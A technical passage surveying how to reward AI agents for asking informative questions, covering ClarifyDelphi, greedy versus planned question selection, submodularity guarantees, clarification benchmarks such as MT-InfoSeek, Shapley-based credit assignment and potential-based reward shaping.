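*ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early reward based on answers that shift a judgement in opposite directions. It uses Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts on short descriptions of actions. Delphi rates offering someone a cup of coffee as good, but the verdict should depend on who gets the coffee, since offering it to a colleague is polite and offering it to a toddler is irresponsible. "Who did you offer it to?" is therefore a useful question, while "When did you offer it?" probably isn't.

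For each question, a second model wrote one answer that would strengthen the verdict and one that would weaken it. Another model worked each answer into the description, and Delphi assigned probabilities to "bad", "ok" and "good" for each version. The reward was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is their average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the midpoint between them. The researchers trained the question-writing model with PPO.

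The user gives only one of the two answers, so nothing cancels. If both answers were equally likely, the reward would equal the expected information gain about Delphi's verdict. But the reward doesn't depend on how likely each answer is. If one answer made "good" certain and the other made "bad" certain, the reward would be the full 1 bit even if only one coffee in a hundred went to a toddler, in which case the expected gain would be only 0.08 bits.

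To evaluate the questions, the researchers asked people whether they could think of both an answer that would support their own verdict and one that would reverse it. The table compares these ratings with the reward for 500 situations:

| Method | Questions with answers both ways, according to people | Average divergence | Answers that changed Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 0.44 | 0.191 | 25% |
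| Always asking "why" | 0.37 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Picking the question with the highest divergence | 0.35 | 0.259 | 33% |
| The question writer before reinforcement learning | 0.34 | 0.144 | 21% |

Training with the reward improved the questions. Directly picking the question with the highest divergence gave the highest reward but hardly improved people's ratings. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest that Delphi's probabilities are not always well calibrated, so relying on them too much can spread its errors. The study didn't test whether the answers led to better moral judgements.

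*Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026), a later paper on moral reasoning, uses a prompt instead of training. The prompt tells a model to list the people affected, predict the consequences and state what it doesn't know before it recommends an action, but the model doesn't ask anyone about those unknowns. Across four models and 100 dilemmas, the share of responses that mentioned no uncertainty fell from as much as 72% to between 1% and 24%.

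*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward arguments rather than questions. A small model wrote arguments about moral dilemmas, judged them against each other in a tournament, and was rewarded based on its own verdicts. The paper concludes that training can make a model more consistent without improving its moral judgement.

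## Choosing one question at a time

An agent that can calculate the expected information gain of every question still needs a rule for choosing among them. The simplest rule is to ask the question with the highest expected gain, update the belief using the answer, and repeat. This is one-step choice, also called greedy choice. The aid in the Battleship experiment worked this way. According to *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021), Lindley suggested the same rule for scientific experiments and added that the experimenter should stop after gaining a predetermined amount of information.

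One-step choice is cheap because the agent never has to think about later questions. How much it loses depends on how the facts interact.

### The 63% guarantee

Suppose an agent needs six yes/no details of a trip, each equally likely to be yes or no. Ana knows details 1 to 3, Ben knows 4 to 6, and Carla knows 2 to 5. The agent has time to ask only two of them. If it chooses one step at a time, it asks Carla first because she provides the most information, 4 bits. Ana or Ben then adds only 1 bit, for a total of 5. Asking Ana and Ben would have provided all 6.

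The loss is limited in problems like this one because the facts have diminishing returns. They are substitutes in Chen and Waggoner's weak sense, and mathematicians call the value v of such facts submodular. In 1978, Nemhauser and colleagues proved that if v is submodular and never falls when a fact is added, one-step choice gets at least 63% of the value of the best set of the same size.

The proof is short. Suppose the agent may ask L questions and has already asked some. Call the difference between the best set's value and the agent's current value the gap. If the agent now asked every question in the best set, it would close the whole gap. With diminishing returns, the separate gains from those L questions add up to at least the gap, so at least one of them closes 1/L of it. One-step choice finds a question at least that good. Each question therefore leaves at most (1 − 1/L) of the gap,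 and the agent ends with at least

1 − (1 − 1/L)^L

of the best set's value. That is 75% for two questions, 70% for three and 65% for ten. As L grows, it approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. In the trip example, the agent got 83%.

Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, applied this result to information. They wanted to place a limited number of temperature sensors in a building so that the readings would reveal as much as possible about the temperature everywhere. The guarantee fails for facts like the two coins but holds for clues that are independent given the target, such as the mechanics' opinions. Krause and Guestrin also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the maximum for such problems unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

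Questions often differ in cost, so Krause and Guestrin divide each question's gain by its cost and pick the question with the highest ratio. To keep the 63% guarantee, their program has to try every starting set of three questions, which takes much longer. A faster version guarantees half that percentage.

The guarantee doesn't apply to the value of a decision. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) proves that the value of information need not be submodular even when the clues are independent given the target, because it may take several observations to justify a different action. For example, when nine in ten faults are in the pump, an agent that looks only one question ahead would ask neither mechanic, even if the penalty for asking were tiny.

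Researchers sometimes assume submodularity where they can't prove it. *Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) studies how to learn about a chosen target when only some measurements are possible, and its guarantees depend on this assumption. In the paper's main model, submodularity holds exactly if every point the agent can measure is part of the target. For cases where it holds only approximately, the paper uses a weaker form of the condition.

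### When an answer should change the next question

The 63% guarantee compares the agent with the best set of questions fixed in advance. An agent in a conversation can do better than any fixed set, because it can use each answer to choose the next question.

Suppose an order will ship today if the warehouse assigned to it has the item in stock. There are four warehouses, each equally likely to have the order and each with a 50% chance of having stock. A manager knows which warehouse has the order but not what is in stock. The agent can ask two questions:

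| Plan | First answer (bits) | Second answer (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step choice: a warehouse, then the manager | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Best fixed pair: the manager and one warehouse | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Planning: the manager, then the warehouse that the manager names | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Choosing one question at a time does as well as the best fixed pair of questions, but gains only a quarter as much information as a planned conversation would. With a third question, it would catch up, because it could then ask the warehouse that the manager named.

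Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause extended the 63% guarantee to conversations like this, under a stricter condition called adaptive submodularity. Like Chen and Waggoner's pointwise condition, it requires that no answer raise the expected gain of another question. One-step choice then gets at least 63% of the value of the best plan, even if that plan depends on the answers.

Information gain often breaks this condition. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) gives the example of a target that is the sum of two unknown quantities plus noise. Learning one quantity makes the other more informative, so neither form of submodularity holds. Even the mechanics' opinions, which are submodular when measured in bits, fail the adaptive condition when nine in ten faults are in the pump. The first opinion is worth 0.105 bits, but if that mechanic says "valve", the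 second is worth 0.24 bits.

### Two hints or two coins

The loss from one-step choice can be much larger when some facts matter only together. Suppose the target is whether two hidden coins landed on different sides, and the agent may ask two of four questions. Two of the questions each reveal one coin's result. The other two each give a hint about the target that is right 80% of the time, and the hints' errors are independent.

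| Questions | First answer (bits) | Second answer (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hints (one-step choice) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| One hint, then one coin | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Two coins (planning) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the start, a hint is worth 0.28 bits and a coin is worth nothing, so the agent takes a hint. The second hint is worth less, but a coin is still worth nothing, so the agent takes that hint too. Asking about a coin never looks useful, so the agent would keep asking for hints if more were available.

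The result can be arbitrarily bad. If the hints were right only 51% of the time, the agent would still choose them and end with less than 0.001 bits instead of 1. This agrees with Chen and colleagues (2015), who found that one-step choice does arbitrarily worse than planning in some problems, as cited in *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (Aronsson and Chehreghani, 2026).

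### Learning traps

Asking more questions does not always solve the problem. In *Complementary Information and Learning Traps*, Liang and Mu (2018) study a series of people who each choose the one source of information that most improves their own prediction, make that prediction, and pass on what they learned. Liang and Mu give the example of research on how sleep loss affects depression. Scientists can measure the hormone cortisol in saliva, but measuring dopamine directly in the brain requires invasive procedures. If earlier researchers developed good methods for measuring cortisol, later ones will tend to study cortisol too, even if they would learn more in the long run by studying dopamine.

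A small version of their model shows how people get stuck. Everyone wants to know a quantity ω. A second quantity, b, is unrelated to ω and has a variance of 20. There are three sources, and each adds a random error with a variance of 1:

- Source A reports ω.
- Source B reports 4ω + b.
- Source C reports b.

Precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, measures how well people know ω. One report from A adds 1 to the precision. A report from B adds only 16 / (20 + 1) = 0.76, because b hides most of what the report reveals about ω. A report from C adds nothing by itself. The first person therefore picks A. Since A reveals nothing about b, the second person faces the same choice and also picks A, and so does everyone after that. But if people alternated between B and C, they would add 4 to the precision with each report in the long run and learn four times as fast.

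Whether a trap is possible depends on the size of what Liang and Mu call complementary sets, which are sets of sources in which each part makes the rest more valuable over many observations. In the example, B and C form one such set, and A forms another by itself because it reports ω directly. Let K be the number of unknown quantities. If every complementary set has at least K sources, people always end up using the best set. If any complementary set has fewer than K sources, some starting beliefs lead people to use it forever, even though a better set exists. In the example, K is two and A is a set of one, so A can be a trap.

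K matters because people who use K complementary sources eventually learn every unknown quantity, including those that only make the sources harder to interpret, and can then judge correctly how useful each source is. People who use fewer sources may never learn enough about the remaining quantities to see that another source is better.

One solution is to give people some information for free. One free report from C lowers the variance of b from 20 to 0.95, and a report from B then adds 8.2 to the precision. Another solution is to base rewards on what people learn over several periods. Someone who could use two sources before predicting would choose B and C, which together add 8.2, over two reports from A, which add 2.

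People in a trap eventually learn ω if it stays the same, though they may learn it arbitrarily slowly. If ω changes, they may never learn its current value, and the average loss can be arbitrarily large. A single agent that makes one-step choices behaves like this series of people, so it can get stuck in a trap even in a long conversation.

### Planning ahead and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to look several questions ahead. The agent considers each question, each possible answer, each question it might ask next, and so on. It then asks the first question of the best plan and makes a new plan after the answer. Looking two questions ahead is enough to find the pair of coins, but if the target depended on three coins in the same way, the agent would need to look three ahead.

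The amount of computation grows quickly as an agent looks further ahead. With 20 possible yes/no questions, an agent that looks one question ahead has to work out 40 new beliefs, one for each question and answer. Looking two questions ahead takes 1,520, and three takes 54,720. If the agent estimates each belief with a language model, even looking two questions ahead may take too much computation.

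Scoring sets of questions takes less computation than planning for each possible answer. With 20 questions, there are only 190 pairs and 1,140 triples to score, and this method would also find the two coins. But a fixed set's score leaves out what the agent gains by choosing later questions based on earlier answers, so in the warehouse example the best pair would score 0.25 bits instead of 1.

*A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) describes another score, which measures how much a fact would add if the agent already knew all the others. In the example with the hints, each coin scores 0.54 bits and each hint scores 0, so the agent would start with a coin. This score fails for repeated facts. If two people know the same date, each person's answer scores 0 because the other could have given it, so the agent would ask neither.

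The survey also covers EC², a score designed to make an agent that chooses one question at a time act as if it were planning ahead. It counts pairs of possibilities that lead to different values of the target and rewards the agent for ruling out at least one of each pair. Two coins can land in four ways, which form four such pairs. Learning that the first coin is heads leaves only one pair, heads–heads and heads–tails. The agent therefore earns credit for three of the four pairs, although the first coin provides no bits about the target. The agent may still prefer a hint to the coin, since a hint also earns credit.

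### Tests in active feature acquisition

Researchers have tested these remedies most directly in active feature acquisition, where a program decides case by case which measurements to take before making a prediction, much as a doctor orders tests for a patient. Each measurement corresponds to a question.

In active feature acquisition, the equivalent of the warehouse manager is an indicator, a feature that shows only which other feature is worth measuring. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (2025) proves that a method never picks an indicator first if it scores each feature by that feature's own relationship with the target. The proof covers information gain and many other scores.

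A program can also learn when to pick an indicator. Aronsson and Chehreghani trained a policy on complete records, where every feature's value is known. During training, their method can therefore reveal any feature the policy selects, follow the whole sequence to the final prediction, and calculate how a slightly different early choice would have changed the result. To make this calculation possible, the method treats each choice as partly selecting several features at once.

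They compared this method with seven others on 12 datasets. It beat one-step methods when some features had delayed value, as an indicator does, and was competitive with them otherwise. It was also more stable than other methods that plan ahead. The synthetic datasets were built to contain delayed value, so the experiments show that planning helps when features have it, but not how common such cases are in practice.

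Planning can also do worse than a one-step method when only a few features can be used. *BRiG-AFA* (2026) tested a different planning method on MiniBooNE, a dataset from a particle physics experiment. The method was less accurate than a one-step method with two or four features, but more accurate with eight or sixteen.

These comparisons are fair only if all the methods have the same kind of budget. A program allowed to use more of its budget on hard cases and less on easy ones can do better than one with a fixed limit for each case, even if both use the same amount on average. Aronsson and Chehreghani warn that an apparent improvement may come from this freedom rather than from better choices.

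Learned policies need records that contain the answer to every question the agent might ask. Hospitals and sensor networks can sometimes provide such records. For conversations with users, the closest substitute is a user simulator that has access to all the hidden facts.

### Tests that hide one fact

A test must hide several facts at once to show whether language models can look for facts that belong together, but earlier tests usually hid only one.

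*Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples* (Toles, Huang and Yu, 2025) uses fact-level masking, which takes trivia questions that require two or three facts and deletes one fact at random. One question asks when the composer of "Persian Surgery Dervishes" was born. The first fact names the composer as Terry Riley, and the second gives his date of birth. A model sees only the first fact and may ask one question. A second model replies with a fact from a list, and a third tries to answer the original question.

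Deleting the fact lowered the score, and the researchers measured how much of that loss the reply recovered. On 400 examples, GPT-4o's questions recovered 46% and those written by one of the researchers recovered 84%. Some of GPT-4o's questions were about information it already had.

When two facts are complements, the task is easier if only one of them is deleted. Given that the composer is Terry Riley, what to ask is clear. If both facts were missing, the model would first have to ask who the composer was, even though the name alone doesn't answer the question.

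Deleting one fact at a time also misrepresents what each fact is worth. If two facts repeat each other, deleting either one removes no information, so both seem worthless. If two facts are useful only together, deleting either one removes their entire combined value, so each seems to be worth that whole amount. Toles and colleagues list repeated facts as one reason a deletion may leave nothing to recover. In the full set of 7,404 examples, only 27.6% could be improved by any reply.

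QuestBench, a 2025 benchmark of logic, planning and mathematics problems, has the same limit. Each problem lacks one fact, and the model has to choose the question that would supply it. The benchmark tests whether a model recognises a missing fact, but not whether it understands that two facts are needed together.

### MT-InfoSeek: several facts at once

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends QuestBench to problems with several missing facts. Its benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, is built around sufficient sets. A set of facts is sufficient if knowing them determines the target, whatever their values are. The number k is the size of the smallest sufficient set.

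One of Huang and colleagues' mathematics problems has k = 2. A total is three times an unknown number C and has three parts, the second of which is 25. To find the third part, the model needs both C and the first part.

The model sometimes needs fewer than k facts, because k covers the worst case. Suppose an animal that can swim is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. It takes three facts to tell all four apart: whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. But if the model learns that the animal has gills, it needs no other facts to identify the shark.

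The benchmark has 9,006 tasks in five domains:

| Domain | What the model has to find | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Whether a statement is true under a set of rules | 1,200 |
| Mathematics | An unknown quantity in a word problem or system of equations | 3,480 |
| Biology | The state that a network of genes settles into | 2,326 |
| Medicine | A diagnosis or next step from a clinical decision tree | 1,595 |
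| General knowledge | The hidden object in 20 Questions | 405 |

In 20 Questions, the models write their own questions, so k isn't defined. In the other domains, each problem appears with the same starting information but different hidden answers, so a model can't succeed by always guessing the most likely answer. In logic, mathematics and biology, a program answers the questions. When several answers are possible, it gives the one that narrows down the target least.

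Huang and colleagues had models estimate how many facts were missing from the logic problems before any conversation. Only 0.6% of the estimates were zero, but the models underestimated how many facts were missing. At k = 2, their estimates were too low more than four times as often as too high. GPT-5's estimates were correct for 93.5% of problems at k = 1, 50% at k = 2 and 25.5% at k = 3.

The models were even worse at naming the missing facts. When they could choose up to four, no model named the exact set for more than 40% of problems at k = 2 or 20% at k = 3. Telling them k helped only a little. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, improved from 22% to 34.5% at k = 2. Models that were given the missing facts solved at least 80% of the problems, and usually more than 95%, so reasoning was not the main difficulty.

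Most of the logic problems have several smallest sufficient sets. The researchers picked one for each problem and ruled out questions that would have led to a different set. When they repeated the conversations at k = 3 with different sets, the results were similar, though slightly better in most cases.

Models did much better in conversation than these results suggest. The next table shows how often they had gathered enough facts to determine the answer by the time they gave one:

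| Model | Enough facts, k = 1 | Enough facts, k = 2 | Enough facts, k = 3 | Right answer, k = 3 | Questions asked, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.3% | 90.8% | 85.8% | 93.5% | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5% | 60.3% | 40.5% | 67.5% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 71.0% | 49.0% | 27.5% | 61.8% | 3.7 |

GPT-5 could name the exact set in advance for only 17.5% of problems at k = 3, yet it gathered enough facts in 95.5% of conversations. It did so partly by asking more than it needed to, continuing after it had enough facts in 81.5% of these conversations. That strategy works when extra questions carry no penalty, as here, but it would suit an impatient user less well.

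Gemini 3 Flash asked an average of only 2.8 questions when three facts were missing. Its 67.5% accuracy overstates how well it asked questions, because each statement is true or false and a guess is right half the time. An outcome reward would also credit lucky guesses.

Some models stopped asking questions early even though they could have continued. When the researchers rejected any answer given before the third question, Qwen3-30B gathered enough facts in 53.2% of conversations instead of 27.5%. GPT-5-mini improved by only 2.9 points, which could be chance. The models also learned from the rejection that they didn't know enough yet, so some of the improvement may come from this hint.

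A model's skill at finding connected facts in one domain poorly predicts its skill in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro gathered enough facts in only 38% of logic conversations at k = 3, but in about 90% of biology conversations at k = 4. GPT-5 did so in 52% to 63% of biology conversations at the same k. Most models solved the original mathematics problems almost perfectly, so the researchers wrote harder ones.

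### A wrong first question

Huang and colleagues found that a poor first question usually doesn't spoil a conversation, even when facts are useful only together. They compared logic conversations in which the first question asked for a needed fact with those in which the first question didn't but the second did. At k = 2 and k = 3, the share of conversations that ended with enough facts differed between the two groups by at most 5 percentage points for 12 of 14 models, and by at most 10 for all of them.

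This comparison leaves out conversations in which the second question also missed, so it shows that one wasted question does little harm, not that models usually recover. The result also depends on the limit of ten questions, because with exactly k questions allowed, a single miss could make success impossible.

The questions after the first three matter more as k grows. At k = 1, models that asked for more needed facts in their first three questions also tended to gather enough facts by the end (a correlation of 0.60). At k = 3, that correlation was −0.05, while the correlation between the number of questions asked and gathering enough facts had risen from 0.19 to 0.66. Models usually did better when they asked the same number of questions one at a time instead of in a batch, because they could use each answer to choose the next question.

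### Order in clinical pathways

In the medical tasks, an early answer determines which later questions are relevant. For example, a doctor needs to know whether a patient's pelvic pain is acute or chronic before choosing an examination. The researchers took decision trees from clinical guidelines and textbooks and hid the last k facts on the path to a diagnosis or decision.

The next table shows how often the final answer was right, counting only conversations at k = 3 in which the model asked for all the needed facts. The number of conversations is in brackets. In half of the tests, the models could read all 59 decision trees.

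| Model | No trees, right order | No trees, wrong order | With trees, right order | With trees, wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82% (61) | 62% (60) | 98% (243) | 93% (15) |
| Qwen3-30B | 70% (23) | 50% (40) | 94% (184) | too few |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% (22) | 40% (45) | 94% (195) | 89% (18) |
| gpt-oss-20B | 39% (23) | 26% (50) | 75% (155) | 63% (27) |

Without the trees, every model did worse when it asked in the wrong order. By the chain rule for information gain, the same answers provide the same total information in any order, so the model must have used the answers less well or known less about the case to begin with. A model that doesn't know the clinical pathway is likely to ask in the wrong order and to misinterpret the answers.

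The results with the trees fit the second explanation. For GPT-5-mini, the difference between right and wrong order shrank from 20 points to 5 once it could look up the pathway, although only 15 of its conversations were then in the wrong order. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving a model the same answers in different orders and comparing its diagnoses.

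## Dividing the reward among the questions

Even if we can measure how much the agent learned over a whole conversation, we still have to choose how to divide the credit among its questions. When facts interact, several sensible rules give different results.

### Four rules

As before, v(A) is the gain from fact A alone and v(A, B) the gain from both facts. Suppose the agent learned A first and then B. The program could use any of these rules:

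- Value alone: each fact earns what it would have been worth by itself, which is v(A) for A and v(B) for B.
- Added value in order: each fact earns what it added when it arrived, which is v(A) for A and v(A, B) − v(A) for B.
- Removal loss: each fact earns what the agent would lose at the end by forgetting it, which is v(A, B) − v(B) for A and v(A, B) − v(A) for B.
- Shapley value: each fact earns its added value averaged over every order in which the agent could have learned the facts. With two facts there are two orders, so A earns ½ v(A) + ½ [v(A, B) − v(B)].

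The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed the last rule in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. The table applies all four rules to the two coins, the repeated fact and the day when one customer added ten parcels and another dropped ten.

| Rule | Two coins (bits) | The same bit, told twice (bits) | Added and dropped parcels (money) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value alone | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | −5 and −5 |
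| Added value in order | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | −5 and +5 |
| Removal loss | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | +5 and +5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Actual value of both facts | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rewarding each fact by its value alone gives a total of 0 bits for the coins and 2 bits for a single bit that the agent heard twice. Removal loss, like the tests that delete one fact at a time, makes the opposite mistakes, giving 2 bits for the coins and 0 for the repeated fact. For the parcels, the two rules give totals of −10 and +10, although the facts together changed nothing.

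Only added value in order and the Shapley value always add up to what the facts are worth together. Added value in order depends on which coin the agent asked about first, whereas the Shapley value is the same in either order because it divides the effect of the interaction equally. In the mechanics example, each mechanic's opinion is worth 0.28 bits alone and 0.18 bits when heard second, so the Shapley value gives each 0.23 bits.

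But equal division rewards needless questions. If an agent already knows the delivery date and asks for it again, the second question would earn half a bit and the first would lose half a bit. The repeated fact also gets the same Shapley values as the coins, even though both questions about the coins were necessary.

The figures for the parcels apply to one unusual day. Averaged over all days in the example, each question is worth 0.6 alone and 1.0 when the planner already has the other answer, so its Shapley value is 0.8. With these averages, every rule gives both questions positive credit.

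### The cost of Shapley values

Calculating an exact Shapley value requires the value of every subset of the facts. Ten facts have 1,024 subsets, and twenty have more than a million. A short calculation gives each subset's value for the coins, but in a real conversation a program has to estimate it, often by simulating how the conversation would have gone.

In *SAVOIR*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for role-played social situations such as negotiation and persuasion, in which each speaker has a private goal. They treated the agent's messages as a group that shares the final score. To value a subset of the messages, their program rebuilt the dialogue with only those messages and the partner's replies to them. Language models then continued the conversation to its end twice, and the program averaged the two final scores.

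The program evaluated at most 200 subsets per dialogue, which still required up to 400 simulated continuations. It concentrated on subsets that contained or lacked only one or two messages, because these reveal most about what a message contributes alone and alongside the others. A weighted regression then estimated the Shapley values. A second model learned to predict these values from the conversation so far, and its predictions served as the reward. The simulations were therefore needed only to prepare the second model's training data.

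The benchmark, SOTOPIA, gives each speaker a score from 0 to 10 for how well it reaches its goal. The closest comparison is with Sotopia-RL, an earlier method that uses a language model to divide the final score among the messages. Both methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Model | All 90 scenarios, with a copy of itself | 14 hard scenarios, with a copy of itself | All 90 scenarios, with GPT-4o | 14 hard scenarios, with GPT-4o |
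|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.91 | 6.21 | 6.71 | 5.90 |
| Sotopia-RL | 7.80 | 7.81 | 8.31 | 6.68 |
| Feng and colleagues | 8.43 | 7.93 | 8.42 | 7.18 |
| GPT-4o | 8.19 | 6.97 | 8.19 | 6.97 |

Feng and colleagues report a 7.5% improvement over the strongest competitor on the hard scenarios with GPT-4o, but that is the improvement over Sotopia-RL. GPT-4o itself scored higher than Sotopia-RL there, and the improvement over GPT-4o is 3%.

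The advantage over Sotopia-RL ranges from 0.11 to 0.63 points, but it may not come from the Shapley values. Sotopia-RL scores each message by what it contributed to the conversation that took place, while the newer method also simulates what might happen next. The simulations could have helped even with a simpler rule for dividing the credit. The results also measure social success as rated by GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would reward questions for the information they bring.

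### Deleting a turn from a finished conversation

Removal loss and Shapley values both require a version of the conversation with some turns missing. Both measures can be misleading when later questions depended on the missing turns.

In the warehouse example, a manager tells the agent that warehouse 3 has the order, and the agent then asks whether warehouse 3 has the item in stock. Together the two answers provide 1 bit. With the manager's answer deleted, the answer about warehouse 3 provides only 0.05 bits, so the manager's answer earns the remaining 0.95. But an agent that hadn't spoken to the manager would have had no reason to ask about warehouse 3. It might have asked about another warehouse or gone to the manager next. The deletion therefore measures how much the manager's answer adds to one particular follow-up question, not what would have happened if the agent had never asked the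 manager.

The follow-up question can also reveal the deleted answer. If a language model estimates the belief from a transcript in which the agent goes straight to warehouse 3, the model may guess that the order is there. The manager's answer then seems less valuable than it was.

A better test is to return to the moment before the question and let the agent continue without asking it. This requires at least one new simulated conversation per turn, and usually several, because results vary between runs. Feng and colleagues did part of this by simulating the rest of each dialogue. But when their program deleted an earlier message and kept a later one, it left the later one unchanged, even if that message had been a response to the deleted one.

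Removal works better among agents that speak in the same turn, because no later question depends on what they said yet. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested removal in teams of three GPT-5 agents that played medical specialists and diagnosed rare diseases. A program scored each contribution to the discussion and turned the highest-scoring quarter into written advice, such as which symptoms to consider first. The agents received relevant advice in later cases, but their parameters didn't change.

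The researchers compared three ways of dividing credit among the agents within a turn. The simplest used a judge model's rating of each contribution. The second estimated what the team would have lost if one agent had said nothing, and the third estimated Shapley values from a sample of the orders in which agents could be added.

| Rule for credit | Right diagnosis ranked first | Right diagnosis in the top three | Right diagnosis in the top ten |
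|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating | 39% | 51% | 75% |
| Removal loss | 40% | 53% | 74% |
| Shapley value | 35% | 49% | 75% |

Hu and colleagues attribute the weaker Shapley result to the remarks each rule selected. The Shapley value averages a contribution over many combinations of agents. A decisive inference therefore lost some of its credit, while remarks that were mildly useful in every combination, such as those that combined other agents' comments coherently, kept theirs. Advice drawn from such remarks improved the discussion more than it improved the diagnosis. Shapley estimates from a small sample of agent orderings are also noisy.

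The one-point difference between removal loss and the judge's rating may be chance. The five-point difference for Shapley values is more substantial, but it comes from a system that keeps only the top quarter of contributions. Such a system benefits from a rule that concentrates credit on a few contributions. Reinforcement learning uses the reward from every turn, so the same rule might not do best there.

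### Why gains in order add up

Added value in order avoids these simulations, because the program only has to score the agent's belief after each reply. Let b₀ be the belief before the first question and b₁, b₂ and so on the beliefs after each reply. Let Φ(b) be a score for a belief, such as its entropy with a minus sign or the logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth. The reward for turn t is the change in the score:

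r_t = Φ(b_t) − Φ(b_{t−1})

For three questions, the rewards add up to:

[Φ(b₁) − Φ(b₀)] + [Φ(b₂) − Φ(b₁)] + [Φ(b₃) − Φ(b₂)] = Φ(b₃) − Φ(b₀)

In this telescoping sum, each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so only the initial and final scores remain. This result depends only on subtraction, so it holds for any number of turns, for complements, substitutes and cancelling facts, and even when the beliefs are wrong. An agent therefore can't increase its total by losing information and then recovering it.

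### Paying for the first coin

The total reward for the two coins is right, but the first question still earns nothing by itself. Whether the agent learns to ask it depends on which rewards the training algorithm credits to that question.

Reinforcement learning algorithms commonly credit an action with all the reward that follows it. For a question at turn k in a conversation of n turns, the middle scores cancel again, and the credit is:

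r_k + … + r_n = Φ(b_n) − Φ(b_{k−1})

Each question can be credited with the improvement from just before it is asked to the end of the conversation. The alternative is to credit each question only with its own gain.

| Credit for each question | Two coins (bits) | The same bit, told twice (bits) | Added and dropped parcels (money) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own gain | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | −5 and +5 |
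| Its own gain and all later gains | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and +5 |

If the credit includes later gains, the agent earns a full bit for asking about the first coin, provided it then asks about the second. The needless repeat still earns nothing, and the parcel question that came first no longer looks harmful. The two credits for the coins add up to 2 bits, but this is harmless because each credit measures how well the conversation went from that point, and the algorithm uses it to compare different choices at that point.

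If each question earns only its own gain, asking about the first coin earns nothing, so the agent has no reason to ask about it. CIGAsk, a method for training models to ask clarifying questions, uses this kind of reward, giving each turn a clipped version of its own gain.

The earlier choice between two coins and two hints shows how the two kinds of credit affect learning. Suppose an untrained agent picks two different questions at random. By the end of the conversation, it gains an average of 0.52 bits if it starts with a coin and 0.34 if it starts with a hint, so credit for later gains would teach it to start with a coin. But the first question's own gain is 0 bits for a coin and 0.28 for a hint, so credit for that gain alone would teach it to start with a hint.

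Credit for later gains works only if the agent sometimes completes the pair. Suppose the agent has learned to follow one hint with the other, which brings 0.46 bits. Starting with a coin is then better only if the agent goes on to ask about the other coin at least 25% of the time. Below that rate, even full credit for later gains will steer it away from the coins. To prevent this, the program would have to make the agent try more unusual sequences of questions, or show it some successful examples first.

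Including later gains also makes the credit noisier, because a pointless question at the start of a conversation gets credit for everything the agent learns afterwards. Training then needs more conversations to average out these errors.

### Extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

A reward for information could also distort what the agent is supposed to do. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a form of extra reward that avoids this problem, called potential-based shaping. It gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives:

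F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F to the original reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever scores the designer chooses. They also proved that no other form of extra reward based on the agent's moves guarantees this for every task.

The first result follows from a telescoping sum. Over n steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀). If a finished conversation always has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), which is fixed before the agent acts and so can't make one policy better than another.

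The potential of 0 at the end is easy to overlook. Suppose the nursery's agent can ask whether the pots are clay or plastic, and the answer provides 1 bit but doesn't affect the choice of van. Let the potential be the negative entropy, let γ be 1, and let each question carry a penalty of 0.1.

| What the agent does | Extra reward for the reply | Extra reward at the end | Total extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
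| Asks about the pots | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Doesn't ask | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With shaping, the extra reward is 1 either way, so the agent does better by not asking, which avoids the 0.1 penalty. If the program leaves out the extra reward at the end, as a plain reward for information gain does, asking brings 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and not asking brings nothing, so the best policy is to ask a useless question. A plain sum of gains rewards the agent for what it knows at the end, while strict shaping only changes when the reward arrives.

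The original theorem assumes that the agent can see its state. An agent that asks questions can't see the target, but it can see the conversation so far, and its belief depends on that conversation. The same proof works with the belief b in place of the state s and Φ(b) in place of Φ(s). The potential can also use the true target, as log-probability gain does. The agent's questions don't change the target, so the initial potential is still fixed before the first question.

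Inaccurate beliefs make the extra reward less helpful for learning, but they don't change which policy is best. This guarantee covers only the best policy, and training may stop well before the agent finds it.

### What breaks the sum

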